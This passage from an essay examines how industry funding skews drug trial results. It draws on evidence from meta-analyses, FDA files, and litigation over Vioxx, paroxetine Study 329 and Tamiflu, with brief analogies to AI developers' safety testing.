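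Company-funded trials do about as well as other trials on standard quality checks, so sloppy methods don't seem to explain these differences. Cochrane found no difference in whether the assignment was truly random, whether doctors could have found out a patient's group in advance, how many patients dropped out, or whether the paper reported all the planned outcomes. Company-funded trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. Siena and colleagues found full protocols for 92% of company-only trials and 72% of the others, although the data were already available for only one of the 303 company-only trials.

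Better blinding should make company trials less favourable to the drug under test, if anything. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found that well-blinded trials were less likely than others to favour the drug under test.

The most likely answer is that these checks cover only part of what a sponsor controls. They test whether a trial answered its question properly, not whether the question was fair. A company could compare its drug with too small a dose of a rival's, but still assign patients at random, blind everyone and report every outcome. The trial would pass every check and still mislead doctors. An AI developer's choice of test conditions raises the same problem. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors'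 products* (2017) reports that the Cochrane authors listed the framing of questions and the design of studies among the ways a sponsor can influence the outcome.

### Rival antipsychotics that beat each other

The clearest signs of a design problem come from trials that compare two companies' drugs directly. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected such trials of the newer antipsychotics, which treat schizophrenia. They took 30 abstracts of company-funded trials, removed the drug names and doses, and asked two physicians who did not know the sponsors to judge which drug each abstract favoured. In 27 of the 30, it was the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different manufacturers paid.

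Two of the researchers then read the full reports for anything that might have tilted the result.

| Design choice | Example in the antipsychotic trials | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A dose that is too high | Competitors' trials allowed up to 10 or 12 mg of risperidone a day, when 4 to 8 mg seemed best; trials by its own maker used 2 to 6 mg | More side effects from risperidone with no added benefit |
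| A dose that is too low | Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, leaving out the more effective 20 mg dose | Olanzapine looks weaker |
| The speed of dose increases | In a short trial, one drug starts at full strength and the other builds up slowly | The slower drug has less time to work |
| The choice of patients | Few reports said whether the trial had excluded people whom the older drug had already failed | The older drug looks weaker |
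| The standard for "equally good" | Some trials accepted a drug with just over 60% of the other drug's effect | A weaker drug passes |

Some of these choices may have been made in good faith. The earliest risperidone trials began before researchers knew the best dose, and no single dosing schedule is ideal for two drugs whose doses must be increased at different rates. Heres and colleagues called most of the problems subtle and said they could not prove that any had changed a result. The two reviewers who looked for flaws knew who had sponsored each trial, which may have influenced what they noticed.

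Pooling trials from all sponsors gives a more consistent ranking of the drugs. The Carlat Psychiatry Report's *Small Efficacy Differences Between Atypicals in Treating Schizophrenia* (2009) describes an analysis that pooled 76 blinded trials with 13,558 participants. On the main symptom scale, olanzapine did better than risperidone, and risperidone did better than quetiapine. This removes the circle in Heres's title and suggests that the trials in which quetiapine beat olanzapine were misleading. But pooling removes sponsors' biases only if they roughly cancel, and if one company funds most of a drug's trials, those trials will dominate the average.

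A company can also avoid comparing its drug with rival drugs. Lathyris, Patsopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials*, examined 577 registered trials by the 15 companies that had sponsored the most trials. About half compared a drug with a placebo, or with the same drug at another dose or given in another way. A placebo comparison is a good way to find out whether a drug works, but it doesn't help a doctor choose among several drugs that work.

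### Which company paid for the statin trials

The study by Bero and colleagues shows that comparing company-funded trials with all others can miss the effect of funding. They defined the test drug as the newer statin in each trial, or as the only statin when the comparison drug was not a statin. Across all 192 trials, company funding made no clear difference to how often the results favored the test drug.

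Among the 95 company-funded trials, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times higher when the drug's own manufacturer funded the trial than when a competitor did. The odds of a favourable conclusion were about 35 times higher. An odds ratio of 20 would arise if, for example, the test drug won 80% of the trials funded by its maker and 17% of those funded by competitors, which would make favourable results about five times as common, not 20 times. The estimate of 20 is very imprecise, with an interval from about 4 to 93, but even an odds ratio of 4 is a large effect.

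Presumably the effect vanished in the full sample because some of the companies funding trials wanted the new drug to do well and others wanted it to do badly, so counting their trials together averaged out the opposing effects. Any study that finds no effect of "industry funding" needs to be checked for this.

More than a third of the trials disclosed no funder, and companies might have hidden their role in trials that went badly. Bero and colleagues worked out that this could explain the result only if competitors had funded nearly all the trials with undisclosed funding whose conclusions favoured the test drug, and the test drug's own maker had funded nearly all the rest. That seems very unlikely.

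Dose is a more plausible explanation. Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 trials comparing statins' effects on cholesterol, almost all of which used non-equivalent doses. Stronger doses lower cholesterol further, so a company that sets both doses can strongly influence which statin appears more effective.

All but three of the 192 trials relied on surrogate outcomes, which are measurements, such as cholesterol levels, that stand in for what patients care about, such as avoiding a heart attack. Surrogates allow shorter and cheaper trials, but a drug can improve the measurement without helping the patient as much as expected. The use of surrogates cannot explain why trials tended to favor the sponsor's drug, because nearly all the trials used them, regardless of who paid.

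### Trials that aim only for "not much worse"

A superiority trial tests whether a new drug is better than an old one, while a non-inferiority trial tests whether it is not worse by more than a set margin. Non-inferiority can be a sensible goal for a drug that is cheaper or safer, but a wide margin makes the test easy to pass. If the old drug improves a symptom score by 20 points, a new drug that improves it by little more than 12 would meet the 60% standard in the table above. If a third drug then met the same standard against the new one, it could have as little as 36% of the old drug's benefit.

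Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, took a random half of the trials published in 2011 and kept the 319 that compared active treatments and had at least 100 participants. Companies funded 182 of these trials, which enrolled 82% of all the participants. The new treatment met the trial's goal in 82% of the company-funded trials and 63% of the others, a risk ratio of about 1.3, which is very close to Cochrane's. Of the 57 company-funded trials that aimed to show non-inferiority or equivalence, 55 did.

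That last figure is less damning than it looks, because non-inferiority trials usually succeed. *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials* (Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues, 2016), a reply to Flacco and colleagues, re-examined 175 non-inferiority comparisons published between 1993 and 2009. The new treatment succeeded in 83% of them, with no important difference between funders.

The non-inferiority design explains little of the overall gap in Flacco's sample. Companies did choose this safe design more often, in 31% of their trials compared with 21% of the others. But that difference alone would have put the company-funded trials ahead by about two percentage points, and they were ahead by nearly 20. Among the superiority trials alone, the new treatment came out better in about three-quarters of the company-funded trials and about three-fifths of the rest. The non-inferiority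 design may still explain why a few weak drugs look respectable.

Rival companies could make comparisons of their drugs fairer by running trials together, since each would object to an unfair dose of its own drug. Flacco and colleagues found only three trials that two companies had jointly funded to compare their competing products.

### Do companies simply back likely winners?

Company-funded trials may report more favourable results than other trials because they test better drugs, in which case readers would have no reason to discount the results. A company tests a drug in small trials first and drops it if it does badly, so the drugs that reach large trials have already shown promise. A public funder may prefer questions on which doctors are evenly divided, where the new treatment should prove better only about half the time.

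If this were the full explanation, which of two drugs did better would not depend on who funded the trial. The antipsychotic trials suggest that it does, but few trials compared each pair. The statin results are also less conclusive than they look, because a company can choose to test its drug against a weaker rival and win fairly, and a competitor can do the same.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, dealt with this problem by comparing psychiatric trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. ScienceBlog gives the example of two antidepressants, Effexor and Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. Three trials are very few, and a split at least this lopsided would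 happen by chance about one time in eight, so the argument depends on the whole collection of drug pairs rather than this one.

The drugs are the same on both sides, so the innocent explanation cannot account for this gap. It may still account for part of the difference in the Cochrane review, where companies and other funders often tested different drugs, but nobody knows how much.

Oostrom's results also cast doubt on the design explanation. Adjusting for each trial's length, dose and size, and for the patients' age, sex and severity of illness, made little difference. Publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often, did matter, and she suggests that registering trials in advance may overcome it. Unpublished trials would also explain the puzzling results of the quality checks, because reviewers assess only the trials that are published.

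This does not rule out trial design as an explanation. Oostrom's measurements might not detect a trial that raised one drug's dose too slowly or recruited patients whom the older drug had already failed, both of which Heres and colleagues thought important. Which doses are fair also depends on the two drugs being compared, so a simple adjustment for dose may miss an unfair comparison. But Heres and colleagues identified only possible causes, whereas Oostrom tested several explanations against each other, so for psychiatric drugs, at least, the evidence is now stronger for missing trials than for design.

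### Studies that found no effect

Not every comparison finds a difference. In *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues (2013) reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or with fibres that feed them. They found no significant link between the funder and a trial's overall conclusion or most of the clinical results.

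The sample was so small that it was unlikely to show a clear difference. Food companies funded 40 of the trials, and only 11 had a declared funder outside the industry. The conclusions were positive in 32 of the 40 (80%) and in 7 of the 11 (64%), a risk ratio of 1.26. This is almost the same as Cochrane's figure for efficacy results and a little below its figure for conclusions. With only 11 trials in one group, the difference could easily be chance, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the usual pattern.

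The trials' conclusions often did not match their results. The added ingredients made no significant difference to most outcomes, and 52 of the 56 trials that measured weight gain found no effect. Yet 49 of the 67 trials reached a positive overall conclusion. Helfer, Leonardi-Bee and colleagues later found a similar pattern in *Conduct and reporting of formula milk trials* (2021). The main outcome was favourable in 69% of trials, but the abstract's conclusion was favourable in 92%. They blamed selective reporting and a lack of independence. Only 17 of the 125 trials published since 2015 were independent of formula companies, according to NutritionInsight's *Lack of transparency?* (2021). This leaves very little independent research to compare with company research.

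Some researchers compare the size of a treatment's effect instead of counting favourable trials. They often compare trials within a single meta-analysis, because it pools trials of similar treatments. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues reviewed such studies in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*. Their preferred measure was the odds ratio in company-funded trials divided by the odds ratio in the others. A value of 1 means that funding made no difference. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* gives a value of 1.01 for cardiovascular trials. The independent group was again small, at 12% of the trials, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

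The effect may also vary between fields. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* covers trials published between 2013 and 2015. In cancer, infectious disease and neurology, company-funded trials had higher odds of a favourable outcome than trials with non-profit funding. This pattern was absent in cardiovascular disease, and trials of devices and procedures showed no difference between funders. Treating all company research with the same scepticism would therefore be too harsh in some fields and too lenient in others.

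One comparison of animal studies found the opposite pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that independent researchers measured larger benefits than companies did. This may be because companies use animal studies to decide whether to fund expensive human trials, so overestimating the benefit would cost them money. Even so, the conclusions favoured the statin in 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies and 21 of 28 others. If the financial explanation is right, companies may be capable of accurate research when they need it for their own decisions, but their published interpretations may still lean towards the product.

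### One ratio with several possible causes

The pooled figures do not establish that industry bias causes the gap, because a gap can appear without any bias among independent funders if they and companies test different drugs. Siena and colleagues write that their results "do not necessarily prove industry bias". Sismondo and Lisa Bero, the Cochrane review's senior author, go further than the figures allow. Sismondo argues that the gap must come from industry bias because non-industry funding has no reason to push results in any consistent direction. Bero called the gap "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress.

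Nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random, and "company-funded" can mean anything from a manufacturer donating some pills to its staff designing the trial, analysing the data and writing the paper. Only 20 of the 95 company-funded statin trials disclosed what the sponsor had done, and the sponsor had been involved in 19 of those. Under the current reporting guideline, set out in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, trial authors are supposed to describe the funder's exact role, which should eventually allow finer comparisons.

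Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* describes a study by Rosa Ahn, Salomeh Keyhani and colleagues in which more than half of the lead investigators of drug trials had personal financial ties to the industry. These ties were associated with positive results even after the researchers accounted for who had funded the trial. Some trials counted as independent may therefore be less independent than they look, which would make the measured gap between company-funded and other trials too small.

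Some arithmetic shows how little the ratio itself reveals about the cause. Suppose independent trials favour the new drug half the time. Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 then implies that published company trials favour it about 64% of the time. Three quite different kinds of company could produce that figure:

- A company with better drugs runs 100 fair trials, wins 64 and publishes them all. Readers should not discount its results.
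- A company with average drugs would win 50 of 100 fair trials, but uses unfair doses or comparators to turn 14 failures into wins. About one in five of its favourable results is then misleading, and a reader of the papers may be able to spot some of them.
- A company with average drugs runs 100 fair trials and wins 50. It publishes every win but only 29 of the 50 failures. Each published trial is sound, and readers can discover the problem only by finding the other 21.

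Real companies probably do some of each. Flacco and colleagues considered all three possibilities and a fourth, that company trials succeed more often because they are more rigorous. They concluded that nobody could yet say how much each contributes. Counting more published trials would make the ratio more precise but would not separate these explanations. To find out how many failed trials went unpublished, researchers need a list of trials that does not depend on what companies chose to publish.

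## What regulators' files and court documents showed about unpublished drug results

A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in its application, along with the outcomes it will measure and how it will analyse them. It must then report the results using those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. The agency therefore knows how all of these trials turned out, including any that the company chooses not to submit to medical journals.

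Researchers can use the list to measure publication bias directly. For every trial on it, they note the FDA's verdict and search for a matching journal article. This shows which trials went unpublished. It also reveals outcome switching, where an article reports different outcomes from those the trial was planned to measure. This is the strongest design for detecting publication bias, because it counts failures as well as successes and nobody has to guess what an unpublished trial found. The closest AI equivalent would be a full list of a developer's safety tests, held by somebody outside the company.

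### Searching without a complete list

Peinemann, McGauran and colleagues had no such list for *Negative pressure wound therapy* (2008), their review of a treatment that uses a foam dressing and a vacuum pump to help wounds heal. They searched four databases, two trial registers and several sets of conference proceedings, and wrote to authorities, two manufacturers and 17 authors. They found 28 randomised trials, of which 19 had finished or stopped early, and nine of those 19 had no full paper. The nine had planned to enrol 1,154 patients, while the ten published trials had analysed 495. The researchers learned a little about the methods of the nine trials but could not get any results.

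The details do not show that the manufacturer, Kinetic Concepts, was hiding failures. It sponsored most of the 28 trials and had published all eight that it completed. Its five missing trials had all stopped early, which it blamed mainly on slow enrolment, dropouts, changes in clinical practice and design flaws. The other four missing trials were complete, but Peinemann and colleagues could not establish who had sponsored them. Without the results, nobody could tell whether the missing trials would have changed the conclusion about the treatment. The search would also have missed any trial not recorded in those sources.

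### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist, had once reviewed drugs for the FDA. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used the agency's reviews to study 12 antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews of the four newest drugs were on the FDA's website, and for the other eight the team used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The reviews covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 adult patients.

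The team then searched for an article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer whether one existed, as a last step by certified letter with a deadline. They compared the main result in each article with the FDA's judgment on the main outcome planned in advance. Most "questionable" trials missed this outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
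|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive, but the published articles presented 94% (48 of 51) as positive. Unpublished trials account for about half of the difference, since the FDA judged 73% of the published trials (37 of 51) positive. The rest comes from 11 trials that the FDA did not judge positive but whose articles presented them as positive. Nine of these articles omitted the planned main result, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favorable one.

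The drugs also looked more effective in journals than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference in average score between the drug and placebo groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' scores vary. On this scale, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. If depression scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the benefit over placebo would be about 2.5 points in the FDA's data and 3.3 in the journals. For all 12 drugs, the published effect was larger than the effect in the FDA's data, by 11% to 69%.

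Here too, missing trials seem to explain more than half of the exaggeration. In the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles reported the remaining trials raised it to 0.41.

All 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers pooled every trial. But the journals got the size of the benefit wrong, which matters to a patient weighing that benefit against side effects. Almost half of the trials failed, so these results don't suggest that companies had designed them to make it hard for the drug to lose. That is harder to do in a placebo trial, because there is no rival drug to give at the wrong dose.

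The study does not show whether the failed trials went unpublished because companies did not submit them or because journals rejected them. Turner and colleagues excluded articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted as unpublished some trials that had appeared in such articles. Because every trial came from a company, the study also cannot show whether universities would have done better.

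Some drug companies said they post trial results on their own websites and that some trials missing from journals are on public registers, according to Medical News Today. Kay Dickersin, who directed a centre for clinical trials at Johns Hopkins University, replied that many studies were neither registered nor reported. Companies could also argue that some trials were too flawed to publish. Turner and colleagues thought patients who had accepted the risks of a trial deserved at least a public explanation.

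According to an update with the same title by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), reporting has improved since. But the same kind of check still finds problems. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (November 2026), the psychiatrist Kevin Kennedy describes spending more than 200 hours on FDA files, trial documents and legal filings about the antidepressant Auvelity. He concluded that a leading psychiatry journal had published a trial as clearly positive although the FDA judged it negative. Because this is only one trial, it can't be used to estimate how common the problem now is.

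### Heart attacks missing from the main Vioxx paper

Turner's study covered only whether drugs work. The best-known case of missing safety data is rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx and promoted as easier on the stomach than older drugs. In a trial called VIGOR, Merck gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Claire Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000. People on rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach problems as people on naproxen, but more heart attacks (17 compared with 4). Merck suggested that the difference in heart attacks arose because naproxen protects the heart.

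The paper left out three heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib, so the true count was 20 on rofecoxib to 4 in the comparison group. The three happened after the paper had stopped counting heart problems, which it did about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. The paper did not mention that the dates differed. It also said that the excess of heart attacks was confined to people who should already have been taking aspirin because of their medical history, but none of the three was in that group.

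The journal's editors, Gregory Curfman, Stephen Morrissey and Jeffrey Drazen, learned of the omission in 2005 through lawsuits against Merck. Lawyers had obtained an internal memo showing that at least two of the paper's authors knew of the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. That December the editors published an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers. The authors answered that they had followed a cut-off date set in advance and that three more events did not change their conclusions. Their defense is partly fair, since the ratio was already alarming at about four to one without them, but the omission supported the reassuring message for people at low risk.

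Merck reported the three heart attacks to the FDA in October 2000, and the agency posted its review online the following February. In August 2001 the cardiologists Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol used the FDA's material in a JAMA paper that warned of a possible heart risk. Merck kept selling rofecoxib until September 2004, when its own trial in people with a history of bowel polyps found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those taking the drug and 26 among those taking a placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo, nobody could attribute the difference to naproxen.

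Documents from the lawsuits also revealed deaths in two trials that tested whether rofecoxib could slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal reported in JAMA in 2008 that Merck had pooled the trials internally in April 2001 and found 34 deaths among 1,069 people on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. The company's report to the FDA that July focused on deaths during treatment, which made the gap look much smaller. That method can miss later deaths among people who stopped taking a drug because it made them ill. Merck denied hiding the deaths and said it had given the FDA the data.

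In the same issue, Joseph Ross, Kevin Hill, David Egilman and Harlan Krumholz described how Merck had produced many of its papers on rofecoxib through ghostwriting, in which somebody not named as an author writes all or much of a paper. According to the documents, Merck's staff or a hired firm often prepared a manuscript before the company recruited an academic to put their name to it. One draft listed its first author as "External author?". Of 72 review articles about the drug, only half disclosed Merck's sponsorship or any payment to the author. Merck said the outside authors had made real contributions and approved the final text.

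According to Sismondo, Merck also used most of the usual ways of biasing a trial's design in one or another of its rofecoxib trials. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits over the drug, without admitting fault.

### Study 329: paroxetine for depressed teenagers

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on adolescents with major depression. The trial, known as Study 329, assigned 275 people aged 12 to 18 to paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or placebo for eight weeks. In 2001 Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 co-authors reported in the Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective".

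*No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) reports that an FDA officer who reviewed the trial in 2002 called it a failed trial because neither drug had clearly beaten placebo. It also reports that GSK's marketing told doctors that year that the trial had demonstrated "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". According to the New York attorney general, American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002, though the FDA had never approved the drug for them.

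*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York sued GSK in 2004 over suppressed and misreported trial data. The company settled and began posting its trial results online. This allowed Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) to analyse every paroxetine trial that GSK had sponsored, published or not, in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*.

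According to McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, other litigation showed that a writer at a medical communications firm, Scientific Therapeutics Information, wrote every draft of the 2001 paper from a summary of the company's report. The named authors had limited input, and in the paper they thanked the writer for "editorial assistance".

The full reanalysis came from Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials, a project founded by Peter Doshi, an editor at The BMJ. It asks companies to publish or correct their trials, and encourages outsiders to do so if the companies refuse. When GSK did not offer to correct Study 329, seven researchers took it on. For *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), they used the clinical study report already on GSK's website, the long document that a company writes about a trial for regulators. They also negotiated access to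 individual patients' data and about 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which doctors had recorded what happened to each patient.

The two main outcomes in the original plan were the change in score on a standard depression scale and the share of patients who responded, meaning that their scores fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was smaller than the 4 points the plan had set as the smallest difference worth having. About 67% of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 55% on placebo. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the difference on any of the planned secondary outcomes that Le Noury and colleagues analysed.

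The 2001 paper got its favourable result from four other outcomes, none of which appeared in the plan or its amendments. According to the company's study report, staff added them about two months before anyone learned which patients had received which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this but never received any. The more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that at least one will look good by luck. The study report compared paroxetine with placebo on 28 measures. If the drug did nothing and the measures were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level would be about 76%. Measures of depression overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

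The reanalysis also found more harm.

| | 2001 paper | Company's study report | 2015 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, paroxetine (93 patients) | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, placebo (87 patients) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All adverse events, paroxetine | 265 | 338 | 481 |
| All adverse events, placebo | 207 | 277 | 330 |

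Much of this difference came from how the events were sorted and labelled. The company's coding system recorded most suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", which sounds like moodiness. The 2001 paper left out side effects that affected fewer than 5% of patients, and it grouped psychiatric problems under "nervous system" with headaches and dizziness, which are common on placebo too. That category had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of 1.8. Without the headaches and dizziness, the counts were 61 and 15, a ratio of about four.

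The evidence on benefit is more secure than the evidence on harm. The new figures on benefit matched those in the company's own study report, and the dispute was over which outcomes should count. To assess harm, the researchers had to interpret doctors' notes. They did this without knowing which drug each patient had taken, but they acknowledge that others might classify some cases differently. GSK let them see the case report forms only through a remote computer system, which was so slow that they checked the forms for just 93 of the 275 patients, and at least 1,000 pages were missing.

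Some of the researchers also had interests of their own. Le Noury and colleagues disclose that David Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in paroxetine cases, and that a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse documents about Study 329. The team put its data online so that others could check the work. Its conclusion that paroxetine was "ineffective" is slightly too strong. The trial failed to show that the drug worked, but a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit.

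GSK told the researchers that the 2001 paper "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015) describes a statement in which nine of the 22 authors also defended the paper. They said that academics were the main authors, with help from the company, and that calling the trial misreported was "pejorative and wrong" even by current standards.

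### The journal's response to Study 329

Critics had been asking the journal to retract the paper for years. *The rules of retraction* (Newman, 2010) described a campaign for retraction by two academics, one of them Jureidini, years after regulators had banned paroxetine for under-18s. The journal's editor, Andres Martin, concluded in July 2010 that no action was necessary. The minutes of a later meeting record that he had consulted the authors, outside experts and lawyers, but not what he found. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges, including an allegation that it had helped to prepare and publish a misleading article about the trial. That December Martin again refused to retract the paper, according to *U. will not back retraction of prof's study* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2013).

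The 2015 reanalysis did not change the journal's position either. Other researchers had cited the paper 334 times by then and 451 times by October 2025. Some were presumably critical, but Jureidini says others treat the findings as sound. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much older trials with serious data problems still affect the pooled evidence on treating adolescents.

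The journal first put a warning on the paper on 30 September 2025, three weeks after the lawyer George Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, under a consumer protection law. He had represented families whose children died by suicide after taking Paxil. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) quotes the notice, which alerts readers to "concerns that have been raised" without saying what they are. Murgatroyd and Jureidini both think the lawsuit prompted the notice. The journal declined to explain the timing, and its owner said only that a review was under way.

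A judge dismissed the case on 24 March 2026, as Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026) reported. He ruled that Murgatroyd had no standing because he had not shown that a journal article was a consumer good or service. The judge did not rule on the paper's accuracy, and Murgatroyd may sue again on other grounds. In April 2026 Murgatroyd was still waiting for the result of the journal's review.

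Murgatroyd had also complained to the US National Library of Medicine, which runs the main index of medical papers. His *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (2026) lists retraction requests in 2009, 2012, 2013, 2015 and 2023, and argues that the 2012 settlement conclusively proves fraud. That claim goes too far, because GSK pleaded guilty to misbranding drugs and failing to report safety data, and did not accept that the article was false. The reanalysis is much better evidence about what the trial found.

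### Tamiflu and the unpublished flu trials

Governments spent billions of dollars stockpiling oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, for a flu pandemic. A main reason was the belief that it prevents complications such as pneumonia. That belief relied heavily on a 2003 paper by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, which pooled ten Roche trials. A 2006 Cochrane review accepted the paper's conclusion.

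In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out to Cochrane that only two of the ten Tamiflu trials in Laurent Kaiser's analysis had appeared in journals. Cochrane's reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, had relied on the other eight without ever seeing them. They asked Kaiser for the data, but he no longer had the files. Roche, the drug's manufacturer, offered access if the reviewers signed a confidentiality agreement and kept even its existence secret. They refused, and Roche then sent them partial reports. In December 2009 the reviewers published an update that left out the eight trials and said there was not enough evidence that Tamiflu prevented complications.

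Roche had promised full study reports but took years to deliver them. Meanwhile the reviewers asked the European Medicines Agency for them, and in 2011 it released more than 20,000 pages under its rules on public access to documents, but these were still incomplete. The BMJ published the reviewers' correspondence with Roche and campaigned for the rest, and in 2013 the company handed over the full reports with patients' identities removed.

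Cochrane's 2014 review used these reports and ignored the journal articles. It included 20 trials of oseltamivir and found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, but did not reduce hospital admissions. Fewer patients on the drug reported pneumonia, but the difference was not significant in trials that used a detailed diagnostic form. Nausea and vomiting were more common on the drug. The reviewers had earlier accepted that oseltamivir prevented complications, but now found no good evidence that it did.

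Roche disagreed and pointed out that regulators had reviewed the full data and approved the drug. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues, whose work Roche had funded through a grant to a research foundation, analysed patient-level data from nine of the company's trials. They found that, among people with confirmed flu, those given the drug had fewer hospital admissions (0.6%, compared with 1.7% on placebo) and fewer chest complications that needed antibiotics. Cochrane had counted everyone in the trials, including people who turned out not to have flu. That is closer to how doctors use the drug, since they usually prescribe it before a test confirms flu, but it could make a real benefit for people who do have flu look smaller.

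Before 2013, outsiders had to rely on Roche's account of what eight trials had found. Once they had the full reports, they could debate which patients to count and check each other's work, although this did not settle the question.

### What lawsuits can and cannot show

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over memos, emails and drafts that can show how a result was left out and who knew about it. The memo about VIGOR showed what particular authors knew and when, which Turner's study could not show. Sismondo cites a similar case in which documents from litigation over citalopram, another antidepressant, showed that company employees had published conclusions the trial data could not support.

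Court documents cannot show how often this happens. People sue over drugs that seem to have hurt them, and their lawyers look for the most damaging papers in the files. If ten drugs out of a thousand ended up in court and all ten files contained evidence of ghostwriting, the rate among the other 990 could still be anything from zero to 100%. The researchers who analyse the files have often worked for the people suing, including several who studied rofecoxib and paroxetine. This does not make the documents less genuine, but it may affect which ones readers hear about.

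Sismondo writes that ghostwriters most likely draft most papers about company trials. This claim about frequency needs other evidence. Joseph Wislar and colleagues (2011) surveyed authors in six leading medical journals about articles from 2008, and found signs of ghost authorship in about 8% of the articles. The real figure is probably higher, because authors have good reason not to admit to it, but the survey doesn't support "most" for medical research as a whole. It covered all kinds of articles, including many with no company involved.

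Complete lists also make it possible to measure how often safety data go missing. Le Noury and colleagues cite a comparison of journal articles and trial summaries for 142 trials of six psychiatric drugs. The articles left out 94 of the 151 deaths and 8 of the 15 suicides reported in the summaries. Full reanalyses are too rare to give a reliable estimate of how often they change a trial's interpretation. A review cited in The BMJ in 2015 found only 37 published reanalyses of clinical trials, five of them by people unconnected with the original study. About a third of the 37 reached a different interpretation, but researchers tend to reanalyse trials that already look suspicious.

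The cases also show how long it can take outsiders to get the evidence.

| What the published record lacked | Who established it | What gave them access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heart attacks in the VIGOR paper | The journal's editors | An internal memo obtained for a lawsuit | 5 years from publication |
| Merck's internal analysis of deaths on rofecoxib | Psaty and Kronmal | Documents from lawsuits | 7 years from the analysis |
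| The planned outcomes and full harms in Study 329 | Le Noury and colleagues | The study report, patient data and case report forms | 14 years from publication |
| The full results of Roche's oseltamivir trials | Hayashi and the Cochrane reviewers | Study reports from the European regulator and Roche | 11 years from the pooled paper |

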